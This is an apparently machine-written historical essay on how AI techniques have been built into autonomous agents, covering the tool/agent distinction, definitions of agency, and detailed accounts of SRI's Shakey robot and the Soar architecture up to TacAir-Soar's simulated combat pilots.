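# How AI techniques have repeatedly been built into autonomous agents, from Shakey and Soar to computer-use agents

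## Agents, tools and what a recurring pattern could show

Most AI techniques begin as ways of computing an answer. A search procedure returns a plan, a set of if-then rules returns a diagnosis, a neural network returns a label for a picture, and a language model returns text. Since the 1960s, researchers have also built the leading technique of the day into systems that act, such as robots that cross rooms, simulated pilots, game players, and software that operates a computer's mouse and keyboard. The general claim drawn from this history is that each generation of AI technique ends up inside an agent. If this is true for reasons that don't depend on who built the systems, anyone who expects a future technique to be used only for advice needs a good argument. The claim supports much less if it rests on a few convenient cases.

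An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action in pursuit of a goal and carries it out. A tool is a system that returns information, such as a prediction, a route or a recommendation, and leaves the action to a person or another program. Agentization means building an existing AI technique, called the core technique, into an agent. The core technique performs the system's main cognitive task. "Agent" and "tool" describe whole systems, so the same core technique can be used in either.

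### Displaying an action and executing it

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, did much to popularize the distinction between tools and agents in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In his account, both kinds of program first calculate from the available data which action would maximize some parameter. A tool then displays the result, with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. For example, Google Maps is a tool. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one, and the user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

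A year earlier, in an email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, Karnofsky had written the idea out as a short program (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). The program predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each prediction against what the user asked for, and reports the best action. Tallinn asked whether it would be trivial to add a main loop that used the predictor to maximize a goal directly. Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely", reasoning that a loop able only to send packets of data might accomplish less than a well-funded human could. Google Maps, Karnofsky wrote, would not drive anyone's car unless the owner connected the car to it, which Karnofsky thought neither easy nor tempting.

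Engineers have since built self-driving cars, which have to observe again after every action, a requirement the two-step contrast leaves out. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes a Waymo car as combining radar and visual data, avoiding obstacles, obeying traffic rules and adapting as conditions change, with route planning as only one subgoal. A route computed at the start of a trip contains nothing about a pedestrian who steps out halfway, so replacing "display" with "execute" in the last line of a route planner would not produce a self-driving car. The work needed to turn a tool into an agent depends heavily on its surroundings. A few lines of code may be enough where these consist of files and network messages, but driving on a public road takes sensors, actuators and a great deal of engineering.

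Karnofsky also argued that programmers can separate calculation from execution in nearly all existing software. Watson, IBM's question-answering program, ran in what he called "agent mode" on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have listed its candidate answers with their scores. If he is right, people choose whether a technique becomes a tool or an agent, and a long run of choices in the same direction needs an explanation. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that competition will keep favouring agents. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, described routinely writing programs that answer a question and, once they do so reliably, letting them act with as little human input as possible.

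### What the word "agent" bundles together

By the mid-1990s the word had spread from AI into robotics, data communications and interface design, with no agreed meaning. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, a survey of the field, proposed a weak notion of agency with four criteria:

- Autonomy: the system operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state.
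- Social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language.
- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there.
- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals, beyond merely responding to events.

A stronger notion, common within AI, also describes agents in mental terms such as belief, intention and obligation. The survey warned that without some discipline "agent" might become a "noise" term. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, thinks something like this has happened. Bent points to two papers at one recent conference. The "agents" in one are language models linked together to make medical decisions, while those in the other are players trained by reward and penalty to play hide-and-seek.

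Social ability is the criterion furthest from current usage. Of the seven influential definitions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare, only one mentions conversation, and it was written for simulated characters in a virtual town. The other three criteria are closer to current usage, but autonomy can mean either running one's own cycle of acting and observing or acting without approval. A program can do the first and still wait for approval before every action. The glossary in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has separate entries for the agentic loop (gather context, act, observe the outcome) and for autonomy, which is low when the system often pauses for approval.

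Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that a program's ability to send an email, spend money or delete a database does not give it permission to do so. Authority depends on the agent's relationship with its principal, the person or body it acts for, rather than on the agent's own workings. An employer could therefore widen or narrow that authority without changing the program.

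This leaves three properties worth measuring separately. The first is the control loop, the cycle in which a program acts, observes the result and uses it to choose the next action. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) summarizes a scheme by Bommarito and colleagues that does not require this loop for minimal agency. In that scheme a goal, perception and action are enough, and repetition belongs to a further set of properties. A script that reads one message, files it and stops could qualify, though it is not an agent in the sense defined above. The second property is authority to act, or how far a system may carry out its choices without a person approving them. The third is how long the system pursues a single goal before it finishes, gives up or comes back for a new one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring something close to this by the length of the tasks a system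 can reliably complete, compared with what the same tasks demand of people.

Their own ratings show why a single score for agency would mislead. On scales from 0 to 5, they give the Go-playing program AlphaGo a 3 for autonomy and ChatGPT-3.5 a 2, but they rate ChatGPT-3.5 higher on effect on the world, complexity of goals and generality.

### A thermostat, a chess engine and a warehouse robot

Any rating must first define what is being rated. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a system counts as an agent depends on where an observer draws its boundary and what the observer accepts as a goal. Even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees fits the description "has the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees". The chess engine below has two rows because the engine alone and the engine connected to a game are different systems.

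| System | Control loop | Authority to act | Time spent on one goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes; each reading determines whether the heater runs | Full, over one switch | Months, but each step stands alone |
| Chess engine analysing a position | None | None; a person picks the move | A single calculation |
| Chess engine playing online | Yes; each reply by the opponent starts a new search | Full, within the rules of the game | One game |
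| Warehouse robot that plans its own path | Yes; it senses continually as it moves | Full over its movements, while a dispatcher assigns the jobs | One delivery, perhaps minutes |

Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether a thermostat is an agent. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) uses it as a simple example of one. Foster's definition would exclude it, because the definition requires a system to generate its course of action at runtime and a thermostat follows a rule fixed in advance. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton and colleagues ask whether a system would behave differently if its actions began to have different effects. A finished thermostat fails this test by itself because it would not adapt to a changed heater. The thermostat and its design process together pass, because the designers would probably have built it differently if they had known of the change.

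Taken literally, the definition of an agent given earlier includes a thermostat, which is a good reason to put more weight on the measures than on the label. The measure of time is awkward to apply here, because a long duration is informative only where later steps depend on earlier ones. A thermostat may hold the same temperature all winter, but it never does one thing to make another possible later. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) rates its action as purely reactive and finds that it has no model of how actions lead to outcomes, beyond what the designers built in.

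A chess engine may search many moves ahead and still pursue no goal once it has returned its answer. Karnofsky counted Rybka, a leading engine of the time, as a tool, and it was one when an analyst used it. People can also give an engine more authority over decisions while its job stays the same. In "advanced chess", where people and engines play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders, according to Gwern. By the early 2000s the human partners left most of the play to the engine and picked among its suggestions. From about 2007 human errors, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games, and the human contribution shrank towards preparing openings.

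Whether a warehouse robot counts as an agent depends on who plans its path. If engineers fixed the path in advance, Foster would not call the robot an agent, even if it carries heavy shelves. A robot that plans a route and replans around a fallen box has a real control loop and moves goods without asking anyone, but its goals are short-term and given to it. It can do more in the physical world than an online chess engine, though it may well spend less time on each goal.

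### What would count as evidence

Convergence pressure is a force that would push AI development towards agents whatever technique it started from. Biologists reason similarly about wings. Birds and bats evolved flight separately, which suggests that flight is advantageous. This inference requires independent starts, similar outcomes and a count of the lineages that never evolved flight.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the evidence depends on whether the cases are independent and whether techniques that stayed tools are counted. Suppose a major technique becomes the core of an agent 90 percent of the time under strong pressure, and half the time without any. Each technique that became the core of an agent then favours the pressure hypothesis by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Six independent cases give 1.8 to the sixth power, or about 34 to 1. If the six go back to only two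 independent starts, the figure drops to about 3 to 1. Each technique that stayed a tool multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.5, or one fifth, which cancels the evidence from nearly three agents. Six independent agents and two tools together give about 1.4 to 1, which is almost no evidence. Other assumptions would give other figures, but a list made up only of agents cannot settle the question under any of them.

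Techniques that remained tools are also the easiest to miss. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* traces the concept of agency in AI from early symbolic planners to today's language-model systems, and a history of agency naturally leaves out techniques that never became agents. A fair count would start from a list of important techniques chosen without regard to what became of them. It would also need a demanding standard for success. With thousands of researchers at work, someone will eventually build almost any technique into an agent, so a single demonstration is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if agents become one of the technique's main uses.

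Similar outcomes need checking too, since systems that share a name may differ greatly. Foster points out that classical planning programs relied on engineers to specify in advance the possible states of the world and the effects of every action, whereas agents built on language models work with tools and settings that nobody has fully modelled for them. Both may have a control loop, but whether they also have similar authority and similarly long goals needs checking case by case.

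Wooldridge and Jennings made an observation that counts against a strong and constant pressure to build agents. They wrote that mainstream AI researchers had given relatively little thought to building agents until the mid to late 1980s, which they found surprising because AI can be defined as the attempt to build them. They were introducing a young specialty and had some reason to stress its novelty, and their claim allows that some researchers did think about agents. Still, a pressure that had little effect on most of the field for some thirty years was either weak or dependent on something else, such as cheaper computers. The definition also makes it harder to infer an outside pressure from the agents that were built, since a field that sets out to build agents will produce some without one.

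This run of cases could have other explanations. Later builders may have inherited the agent design from earlier ones, which would make several cases part of a single tradition. The same funders, including military research agencies, may have repeatedly paid for agents because they wanted machines that act. People recounting this history may also remember the techniques that were built into agents and forget those that were still used only to give advice.

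## Shakey: planning programs given a robot body

Shakey was a robot that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, built and ran between 1966 and 1972. It combined the two leading AI techniques of its time, heuristic search and logical proof, with a television camera and wheels.

### Programs that printed answers

Most AI programs of the decade before Shakey took a problem in symbols and returned a solution in symbols. Computers were too slow to try every possibility, so researchers used heuristic search, which uses rules of thumb to choose what to try first. In *Shakey* (2017), by Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, Edward Feigenbaum recalls that the young field had few powerful ideas, and lists programs that proved theorems in logic and geometry or solved calculus problems. The General Problem Solver, by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, was designed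 to be less specialized. It used means-ends analysis, comparing the current situation with the goal and picking an operation that would reduce the difference. If that operation was not yet possible, making it possible became the next goal.

John McCarthy and others preferred to use logic to make programs general. They wrote facts as formulas and let a theorem prover derive what followed. In the late 1960s Cordell Green extended this approach to answering questions, since a proof that something exists can also identify it. All of these programs were tools for people to use rather than autonomous agents.

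In the early 1960s, Henry Ernst at MIT built a machine that could act by connecting a remote-controlled mechanical hand to a small computer and adding touch sensors. According to Raphael's *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute* (1972), the most complex thing it could do was grope about a table top and pick up any object it bumped into. It had sensors and a body but nothing resembling the General Problem Solver.

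In January 1965 SRI proposed to develop "intelligence automata" for "reconnaissance applications". Peter Hart, a member of the team, says the research motive was different and that Charles Rosen, the driving force behind the proposal, wanted a test bed that would bring all the subfields of AI together in one system. The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) sponsored the work through contracts with an Air Force development centre, NASA and the Army Research Office. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a compilation of the project's reports, credits Ruth Davis, a senior Defense Department official, with the vision to start this and other robotics projects.

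The first project report, from 1966, gives the objective as developing techniques "enabling an automaton to function independently in realistic environments". The researchers and their funders therefore wanted an agent from the start. SRI did not start with a successful planning tool and then make it act because of pressure from users or competitors. So Shakey is rather weak evidence that the technique itself creates pressure to build agents.

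### A first version without feedback

The team kept the machinery simple and gave the robot no arm. They mounted a rack of electronics on a platform about three feet long and two feet wide. The robot had a camera, a range finder, wire "cat-whiskers" that detected contact, and a bar for pushing boxes. The computer was too big for the robot to carry, so it controlled the robot by radio.

SRI finished the first complete system late in 1969. Its planner was a theorem prover using a method of Green's, which labels every changeable fact with the state of the world in which it holds. To get a window closed, the user asked for a proof that some state exists in which the window is closed, and the proof then gave the sequence of actions. But logic does not assume that things stay as they were. In Raphael's example, the planner needs a separate axiom to establish that an open window remains open when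 the robot moves. This is one form of the frame problem, the difficulty of specifying everything that an action leaves unchanged.

Execution was even cruder, with a trivial program translating the plan into a series of calls to the routines that moved the robot, and nothing checking whether any of them had worked. Raphael writes that a long, complicated plan had "virtually no chance of being successful", even if it was essentially correct, because one small inaccuracy could ruin everything after it. The first Shakey comes close to Karnofsky's two-step picture of calculating an action and then executing it, which was not enough for longer tasks.

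### The four layers of the second version

By 1971 SRI had replaced the computer with a larger one and rewritten nearly all the software, but left the vehicle almost unchanged. The new software had four layers.

Shakey's lowest level of control consisted of actions such as ROLL, TURN, TILT and PAN, and included a few reflexes. For example, the vehicle normally stopped when a whisker touched something, and it backed off six inches after pushing against an immovable object.

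The second layer held intermediate-level actions, such as going through a doorway or pushing a box. The team wrote them as Markov tables, which are ordered lists of conditions, each paired with an action. The program scans down the list, performs the action for the first true condition, and goes back to the top. In the doorway table that Kuipers and colleagues reproduce, the first line has the robot drive through if it is in front of an open door. The next has it align itself if it is merely near an open door. Further lines have it photograph a door whose status is unknown and give up at a closed one. If no other line applies, the last has it drive to a point near the door.

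The table had no fixed sequence of steps. If the robot failed to line up with the door, the same condition was still true on the next scan, and the robot tried again. To avoid endless repetition, the program counted how often it had used each line and by default stopped after three attempts. The routines also updated a shared model of the world, a list of about 170 logical statements in one set of experiments. A higher routine used this model to check whether a lower one had succeeded.

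The third layer was the planner, STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), which combined the means-ends analysis of the General Problem Solver with theorem proving. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) distinguishes an operator from the routine it describes. Applying an operator changes a list of statements during planning, whereas running the routine moves the robot. Each operator has preconditions, which must be true before it can be applied, a delete list of statements that the action may make false, and an add list of statements that it makes true. All other statements carry over unchanged. This convention removed the need for axioms about windows staying open, and the theorem prover only had to prove statements about one state at a time.

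Above STRIPS sat PLANEX, the executive, which ran the plans and monitored the results.

### Fetching a box

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) works through a small task. The robot is in Room 1, and Box 1 is next door in Room 2. The goal is to get a box into Room 1. The planner can use two operators.

| | Go through door *d* from room *x* to room *y* | Push object *b* through door *d* from room *x* to room *y* |
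|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Robot is in *x*; *d* connects *x* and *y* | Robot and *b* are in *x*; *d* connects *x* and *y* |
| Delete list | Robot's old location | Old locations of robot and *b* |
| Add list | Robot is in *y* | Robot and *b* are in *y* |

STRIPS first tries to prove that the goal is already true, and fails. It then looks for an operator whose add list would let the proof continue, and finds one that pushes Box 1 into Room 1. The preconditions of that push become a subgoal. The box is in Room 2, so the robot has to be there too, but it is in Room 1. Going through the door would put it in Room 2, and the preconditions for this are already true. STRIPS applies the operator, which deletes "robot is in Room 1" from the model and adds "robot is in Room 2". The push is now possible, and applying it makes the goal true. The finished plan is to go through the door into Room 2,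 then push Box 1 through it into Room 1.

A planning tool could stop after printing those two lines, but STRIPS also passed PLANEX a triangle table, which recorded why each step was there. Each row lists what one step needs, and each column lists the facts that an earlier step added and later steps left intact. An extra column lists facts that were true at the outset. For any point in the plan, a rectangular block of the table, called a kernel, contains exactly the facts that must hold for the remaining steps to work. STRIPS also replaced specific rooms and doors with variables wherever the logic of the plan allowed. For the box task, PLANEX would check three kernels, starting with the last.

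| Order of checking | What must be true | What PLANEX does |
|---|---|---|
| First | Box 1 is in Room 1 | Stops, because the task is done |
| Second | Robot is in the same room as Box 1, and a door connects it to Room 1 | Runs the push |
| Third | Robot is in a room next to the one with Box 1, which has a door to Room 1 | Sends the robot through the door to the box |
| If none is true | | Calls STRIPS for a new plan |

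If the box slips off the push bar halfway across Room 2, the pushing routine stops and PLANEX scans the kernels again. Box 1 is not in Room 1, so the first check fails. The robot and the box are still together in Room 2, so the second check succeeds and PLANEX runs the push again. If somebody had meanwhile carried the box into Room 1 and the model recorded this, the first check would succeed and the robot would stop without pushing anything. The same procedure handles both mishaps and helpful changes, so programmers don't have to write a separate rule for each mishap.

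SRI tested a harder case in an experiment that the team scripted in advance and later filmed. An operator typed an English instruction to block the door between the clock room and the computer room with Box 2. STRIPS planned a route into the clock room through a "mystery room" whose contents were not in the model. Once Shakey was there, the experimenters were to put another box in front of the next door. A vision routine located the obstacle and recorded the door as blocked. The stored plan, with its variables, also fitted a route from the mystery room through the computer room. PLANEX switched to that route without calling STRIPS, and Shakey entered the clock room through the door it then blocked.

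The variables made a practical difference. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes a scenario for an earlier version of PLANEX in which a closed door leaves no kernel true, and STRIPS then has to plan a detour through two other doors.

### Why carrying out a plan is harder than printing it

Hart describes a "chasm" between planning for a physical robot and planning in the abstract. Fikes and colleagues give three reasons for it: an action may not do what it was meant to do, sensors may return inaccurate data, and small mechanical errors add up. Even when a plan is correct for the world described in its premises, a robot needs a way to find out when the world no longer matches them.

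Shakey's wheels slipped a little, so its estimate of its position got worse with every move. The software tracked this uncertainty. When it exceeded a set tolerance, a routine photographed a nearby landmark, such as a door frame, and corrected the estimate.

The obvious alternative was to make a new plan after every step. Fikes and colleagues thought this would solve many of the problems but take too much computation. On four test problems with plans of four to seven steps, their system took between 3 and 14 minutes when it started from scratch. Reusing stored plans cut the longest time to under five minutes and let the system find an eleven-step plan that it could not find before. Part of PLANEX's design was therefore a response to slow computers. A faster machine could have replanned more often, but it would still have had to observe the results of its actions and compare them with what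 the plan required.

### What Shakey could and could not do

The second Shakey was an agent by any reasonable reading of the definition. It had a control loop in its Markov tables and another in PLANEX. It had wide authority to act within its few rooms and moved boxes without approval, although PLANEX could abandon a task and request help from a person at a teletype. It spent little time on each goal. A person supplied each task, and the robot had no further goal once it finished.

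Shakey's environment was also designed for it. The test area had seven rooms, eight doors and several large boxes. The team painted the boxes so that the camera could pick out their edges, and used dark baseboards to help the robot find the walls. Shakey could drive up a gentle ramp but could not open a door. Feigenbaum guesses that it probably never covered a full kilometre in its working life. Raphael notes that the robot was the only active element in its surroundings, so nothing else moved while it planned. Plans had to be straight sequences, without loops or branches, so the system could not properly represent a task like "Go down the hall and take a picture through every open doorway".

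Vision was a bigger obstacle than the team had expected. The 1966 ground rules excluded extensive research on it, on the assumption that existing methods would be adequate. Those methods proved inadequate, so the team had to develop its own.

### The money moves elsewhere

In February 1972 Raphael listed research for the next few years, including moving obstacles, plans with loops, and several robots working together, but the project ended that year. Hart writes that the funding climate had changed, though the team still had exciting ideas. In Feigenbaum's account, ARPA's support shifted from robotics to a national project on speech understanding and to knowledge-based systems, which apply stored expert knowledge to a problem. SRI went on to work on both.

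Raphael mentions that SRI had just started its own speech project, partly in the hope of directing the robot through a microphone. The robot lost its support just as research on its intended speech interface was in favour. Knowledge-based systems, or expert systems, were still mostly used to give advice. There may still have been a general pressure towards building agents, but in 1972 it did not outweigh one funder's change of priorities.

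Roboticists were also slow to build on Shakey. Feigenbaum describes evaluating a large humanoid robot for a Japanese corporation in 1993. It walked reliably and climbed stairs, but had no problem-solving software and no goal-directed behaviour, although it had ample room inside for a computer. He adds that even in 2015 most robots in laboratories and companies lacked AI capabilities that Shakey had in the 1970s. He was speaking at a celebration of the project and had reason to stress how far ahead it had been. Still, two decades of machines with only a planner or only a robot body would be surprising if there were a strong tendency to combine the two.

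### What outlived the robot

Several of the techniques spread far more widely than the robot did. The best known is A\*, which Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael developed for finding routes. For each point *n* that the search reaches, A\* computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the path from the start to *n* and h(n) is an estimate of the cost from *n* to the goal. The search always continues from the point with the lowest total. As long as h never overestimates the remaining cost, the first complete path that A\* selects is a shortest one. The most prestigious journals of the day rejected the paper, and it came out in 1968 in a less prominent one. Hart suspects that the editors had sent it to mathematicians, who saw little interest in proofs about finite networks.

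Shakey did not use A\* for all its path planning. According to the reports that Nilsson collected, the second version planned paths within a room with a simpler breadth-first search, which saved computing time by accepting the path with the fewest straight legs. Today most route-finding programs for maps use variants of A\*, and most of these programs are tools rather than agents. Linguists have used A\* to parse sentences, and game developers have used it to move computer-controlled characters. Later robots have used it too, including NASA's Curiosity rover, which plans its way around obstacles on Mars with a descendant called Field D\*.

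The STRIPS program disappeared, but most modern planners are based on its way of describing actions. One of them scheduled production at an Australian brewery, producing a plan for people and other machines to follow. The Hough transform, a method for finding lines in images, has a similar history. Paul Hough had patented a version that described each line by its slope, which becomes infinite when the line is vertical. Hart and Richard Duda instead described a line by an angle and a distance, using the equation ρ = x cos θ + y sin θ. Each point in the image then corresponds to a curve representing all the possible lines through it, and where many curves cross there is probably a real line. Cars use this method to detect lane markings and warn a driver who is drifting, but the driver still does the steering.

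This list comes from Nilsson's part of the 2017 article, and as a member of the team he had good reason to choose impressive examples. Still, the list suggests that building a technique into an agent does not determine how the technique is used later.

Later agents also had layered designs like Shakey's. Nilsson names an autonomous underwater vehicle and Remote Agent, a NASA program that controlled the space probe Deep Space 1 for parts of several days in May 1999. Mission staff gave Remote Agent goals instead of the usual detailed commands. A planner on board turned the goals into a schedule, an executive carried it out, and a third component diagnosed faults from the spacecraft's sensor readings. Software engineers had used layers before Shakey, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the later designs came directly from it.

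On the second day the executive failed to send a command to switch off the ion engine, and ground controllers suspended the test. Engineers traced the fault to two processes that were waiting for each other, a rare timing error that had not shown up in ground tests. A shorter run later that week met the remaining objectives. The bug was in the executive, which a program doesn't need if it only prints its plans.

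## Soar: a problem solver turned into a simulated pilot

Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and decision procedures meant to support intelligent behaviour across many tasks. Allen Newell, who had created the General Problem Solver with Herbert Simon, began work on it around 1980 with two students, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. Unlike Shakey's designers, who wanted a robot from the start, they began with puzzles and connected Soar to a robot arm, and then to simulated aircraft, only after several years.

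### One architecture for many methods

AI researchers already had several general search methods, such as means-ends analysis and hill climbing, which always takes the step that most improves the situation. Programmers usually picked a method and wrote a separate procedure for it. In *SOAR*, Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987) set out to build a single system that could handle anything from routine jobs to open-ended problems, use whichever method a task required, and learn from every task.

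Soar treated every task as a search through a problem space, a set of possible states and operators that turn one state into another. In the eight puzzle, the states are arrangements of eight numbered tiles on a three-by-three board, and the operators slide a tile into the gap. Soar held all its long-term knowledge as production rules, which are if-then statements, and these rules determined how it searched. If some rules scored the states and others gave preference to operators that led to higher scores, Soar performed hill climbing, even though nobody had written a procedure for it.

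By the end of 1986 the team had run Soar on the Tower of Hanoi, tic-tac-toe, syllogisms and small theorem-proving problems, and had rebuilt about a quarter of R1, an expert system that configured computers. In all these tasks Soar was a tool that took a problem and worked out a solution. The report, dated December 1986 and issued the following year, lists "interaction with external task environment" among the major aspects still missing.

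Besides lacking cameras and motors, Soar relied on being able to undo its moves. The tiles in its eight puzzle were data in its own memory, so it could return to an earlier arrangement by selecting the old state again. A robot that has knocked over a stack of blocks cannot do this. Still, the designers already meant Soar to deal with an outside world, since they listed the gaps partly to make clear what it was intended to cover.

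### The decision cycle

*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes the cycle that a modern Soar agent repeats for as long as it runs. The example in the table is a mobile robot that has to pick up an object.

| Phase | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Data from the sensors enter working memory, the short-term store that the rules test | The robot sees the object some way ahead |
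| Elaboration | All matching rules fire in parallel to describe the situation, propose operators and compare them | One rule checks whether the object is within 8 inches. It is not, and the path is clear, so another rule proposes moving forward |
| Operator selection | A fixed procedure uses the comparisons to choose one operator | Moving forward is the only proposal, so Soar selects it |
| Application | Rules for the selected operator fire | A rule writes a "move forward" command |
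| Output | The command goes to the motors | The robot moves, and the next cycle starts with fresh input |

Many rule-based systems choose and run a single rule on each cycle. A Soar rule usually contributes only part of a decision by adding a preference, such as that one operator is acceptable, better than another, or ruled out. A proposal to use an operator lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. If somebody steps in front of a robot, the proposal to move forward disappears, and the programmer doesn't need to write a rule to cancel it.

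The 1986 version had a simpler cycle, with an elaboration phase followed by a decision. It had no input or output phases, which a program that solves puzzles in its own memory does not need.

### When two moves tie

When the rules do not settle what to do, Soar reaches an impasse and automatically creates a substate, a separate workspace for resolving it. An impasse can arise because no rule proposes an operator, the preferences do not pick out one of several, or Soar has no rule for carrying out the operator it selected. Soar uses the same decision cycle inside the substate, so an impasse there creates another substate.

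Suppose blocks A, B and C lie on a table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The agent has rules that propose any move achieving part of the goal.

1. The rules propose "put A on B" and "put B on C". No rule prefers either, so the two operators tie and Soar creates a substate.
2. In the substate, Soar tries "put A on B" on an internal copy of the situation. B now has a block on top of it, so the arm cannot move it onto C without first undoing the move.
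3. Soar tries "put B on C" instead. A can then go on B, which completes the tower.
4. The substate produces a preference for "put B on C". This breaks the tie, Soar removes the substate, and the arm moves B.
5. Soar stores a new rule. If the goal requires *x* on *y* and *y* on *z*, all three blocks are clear, and rules have proposed both moves, then prefer putting *y* on *z*.

In the last step, called chunking, Soar traces back through the rules that produced the result and finds which facts from outside the substate they depended on. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. The names of the blocks played no part in the reasoning, so the rule applies to any three blocks arranged the same way. Next time, the rule fires during elaboration and no tie occurs.

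Shakey's designers had rejected making a new plan after every step because it took too much computation. Soar makes a new decision on every cycle, but chunking reduces the computation this takes. Once Soar has learned the relevant rules, it can decide by matching them, without searching. It can also abandon a search that events have made pointless. In one of Laird's examples, an agent is working out which of several blocks to move when a person takes away all but one. The proposals to move the other blocks disappear, Soar selects the one that remains, and the substate ends.

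### A robot arm and a camera

By 1989 Laird and others at the University of Michigan had connected Soar to a Puma robot arm and a camera mounted above a table. Laird, Yager and colleagues describe the system in *Learning in Tele-autonomous Systems using Soar*. Robo-Soar, as it was called, had to line up small blocks scattered over the work area. A separate computer processed the images and passed on the blocks' positions. The arm obscured the camera's view whenever it reached for something, so the team added operators that moved the arm out of the way.

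Robo-Soar started with rules that proposed every legal move and rules that simulated what each move would do. It had no rules for choosing between moves, so it reached a tie at nearly every step. In the substate that followed, it waited for a person to suggest which move to examine first, and chose one at random if no advice came. It then searched ahead to check that the move led to the goal. One rule it learned this way makes lowering the gripper the best choice when the gripper is empty and in a safe position above a block that has to move. After learning such rules, Robo-Soar could do similar tasks without help.

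The team then replaced the cubes with triangular prisms, which the gripper could lift only by their vertical faces. From above, a prism looked like a cube with a line down the middle, and Robo-Soar's rules didn't take the line into account. The gripper closed on the sloping sides and failed to lift the prism. With only its own knowledge, Robo-Soar would have repeated the attempt indefinitely, because its internal simulation kept predicting success. Searching ahead couldn't reveal the mistake because it relied on the same faulty simulation.

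Chunking could add rules but not change old ones, so the team wrote general recovery rules that let Soar override bad ones. After a failure, these rules forced an impasse at every decision. A person could then advise against a move and point out the feature that mattered, and Soar learned new rules that corrected the choice. Shakey's executive could detect that an action had failed and try again or request a new plan. Robo-Soar could also correct some of its knowledge about when an action would work, though it needed a person's guidance.

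### What the architecture already supplied

*Robo-Soar* (1991), a later journal article on the system, reports that Soar could interact with the world, plan, react and learn without any special-purpose modules. This is a fair description of the decision-making. The 1986 design already had a repeating cycle, a stack of goals and subgoals, and a way to learn from search. It also constantly checked whether any goal in the stack was finished and, if so, dropped work on the subgoals below it. This saved effort in puzzles, and it also let a robot respond to changes in its surroundings.

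Other parts did need work. The acknowledgements in *Learning in Tele-autonomous Systems using Soar* (1989) credit Mark Wiesmeyer with developing Soar's input and output interfaces and Karen McMahon with implementing Soar 5.0, the version that Robo-Soar used. In this version an operator could change the current state directly, whereas earlier versions created a new state at every step and copied over whatever had not changed. The agent also had to predict where a block would be after a move, because the camera could not confirm this until the arm was out of the way.

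Soar already had a loop, so to turn it into an agent, the developers had to connect that loop to things that changed by themselves and took time to respond. They could then use the architecture with other bodies. *Integrating, Execution, Planning, and Learning in Soar for External Environments* (1990) describes Soar controlling both the Puma arm and a small mobile robot.

Each new body also needed its own knowledge. In *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition*, Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom (1996) write that behaviour equals architecture times content, and that an architecture alone does nothing. For the next agent, the content was a military pilot's knowledge.

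### Pilots for a simulated war

ARPA, also called DARPA, was building networks of simulators for training in large virtual battles. It wanted about 50,000 vehicles and other participants, but costs limited direct human participation to about 1,000 people. Existing computer-controlled forces could carry out simple manoeuvres, but human controllers had to manage the rest, and each controller took about six months to train. A program that only recommended manoeuvres would have been little use, because every aircraft would still have needed a human pilot.

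Work on TacAir-Soar, a Soar program that flew simulated military aircraft, began in 1992. Its developers gave it a software cockpit that supplied radar contacts, radio messages and instrument readings as numbers and symbols. Because the program did not have to read its altitude from an image of a dial, it avoided the vision problems that had taken up so much of the Shakey team's time. The simulator also restricted the program to what a human pilot could perceive and to turns that a human body could withstand.

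In a November 1994 exercise with about 2,000 real and simulated participants, TacAir-Soar more than once shot down human pilots flying in simulators. It also lost aircraft to missile batteries its developers did not know about.

TacAir-Soar's largest test was the Synthetic Theater of War in 1997, an operational training exercise that ran for 48 hours without a break. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that TacAir-Soar flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in the exercise. It also reports that the system could carry out most of the missions the US military flies in such aircraft, and could accept new orders in flight. The paper describes the innovation as mainly one of scale and integration. The exercise is good evidence that Soar agents could run in large numbers for two days, but weaker evidence about how well each one flew.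 Individual simulated pilots also did not necessarily pursue one goal for the full 48 hours.

### Flying next to people

The following year, TacAir-Soar took part in a smaller exercise, RoadRunner '98, a week of Air Force training in July 1998. It flew more than 200 sorties, many of them alongside people in high-fidelity simulators. Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison report in *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises* that its formation flying was good, but that experts watching up close noticed jerky flight corrections that more casual observers had missed.

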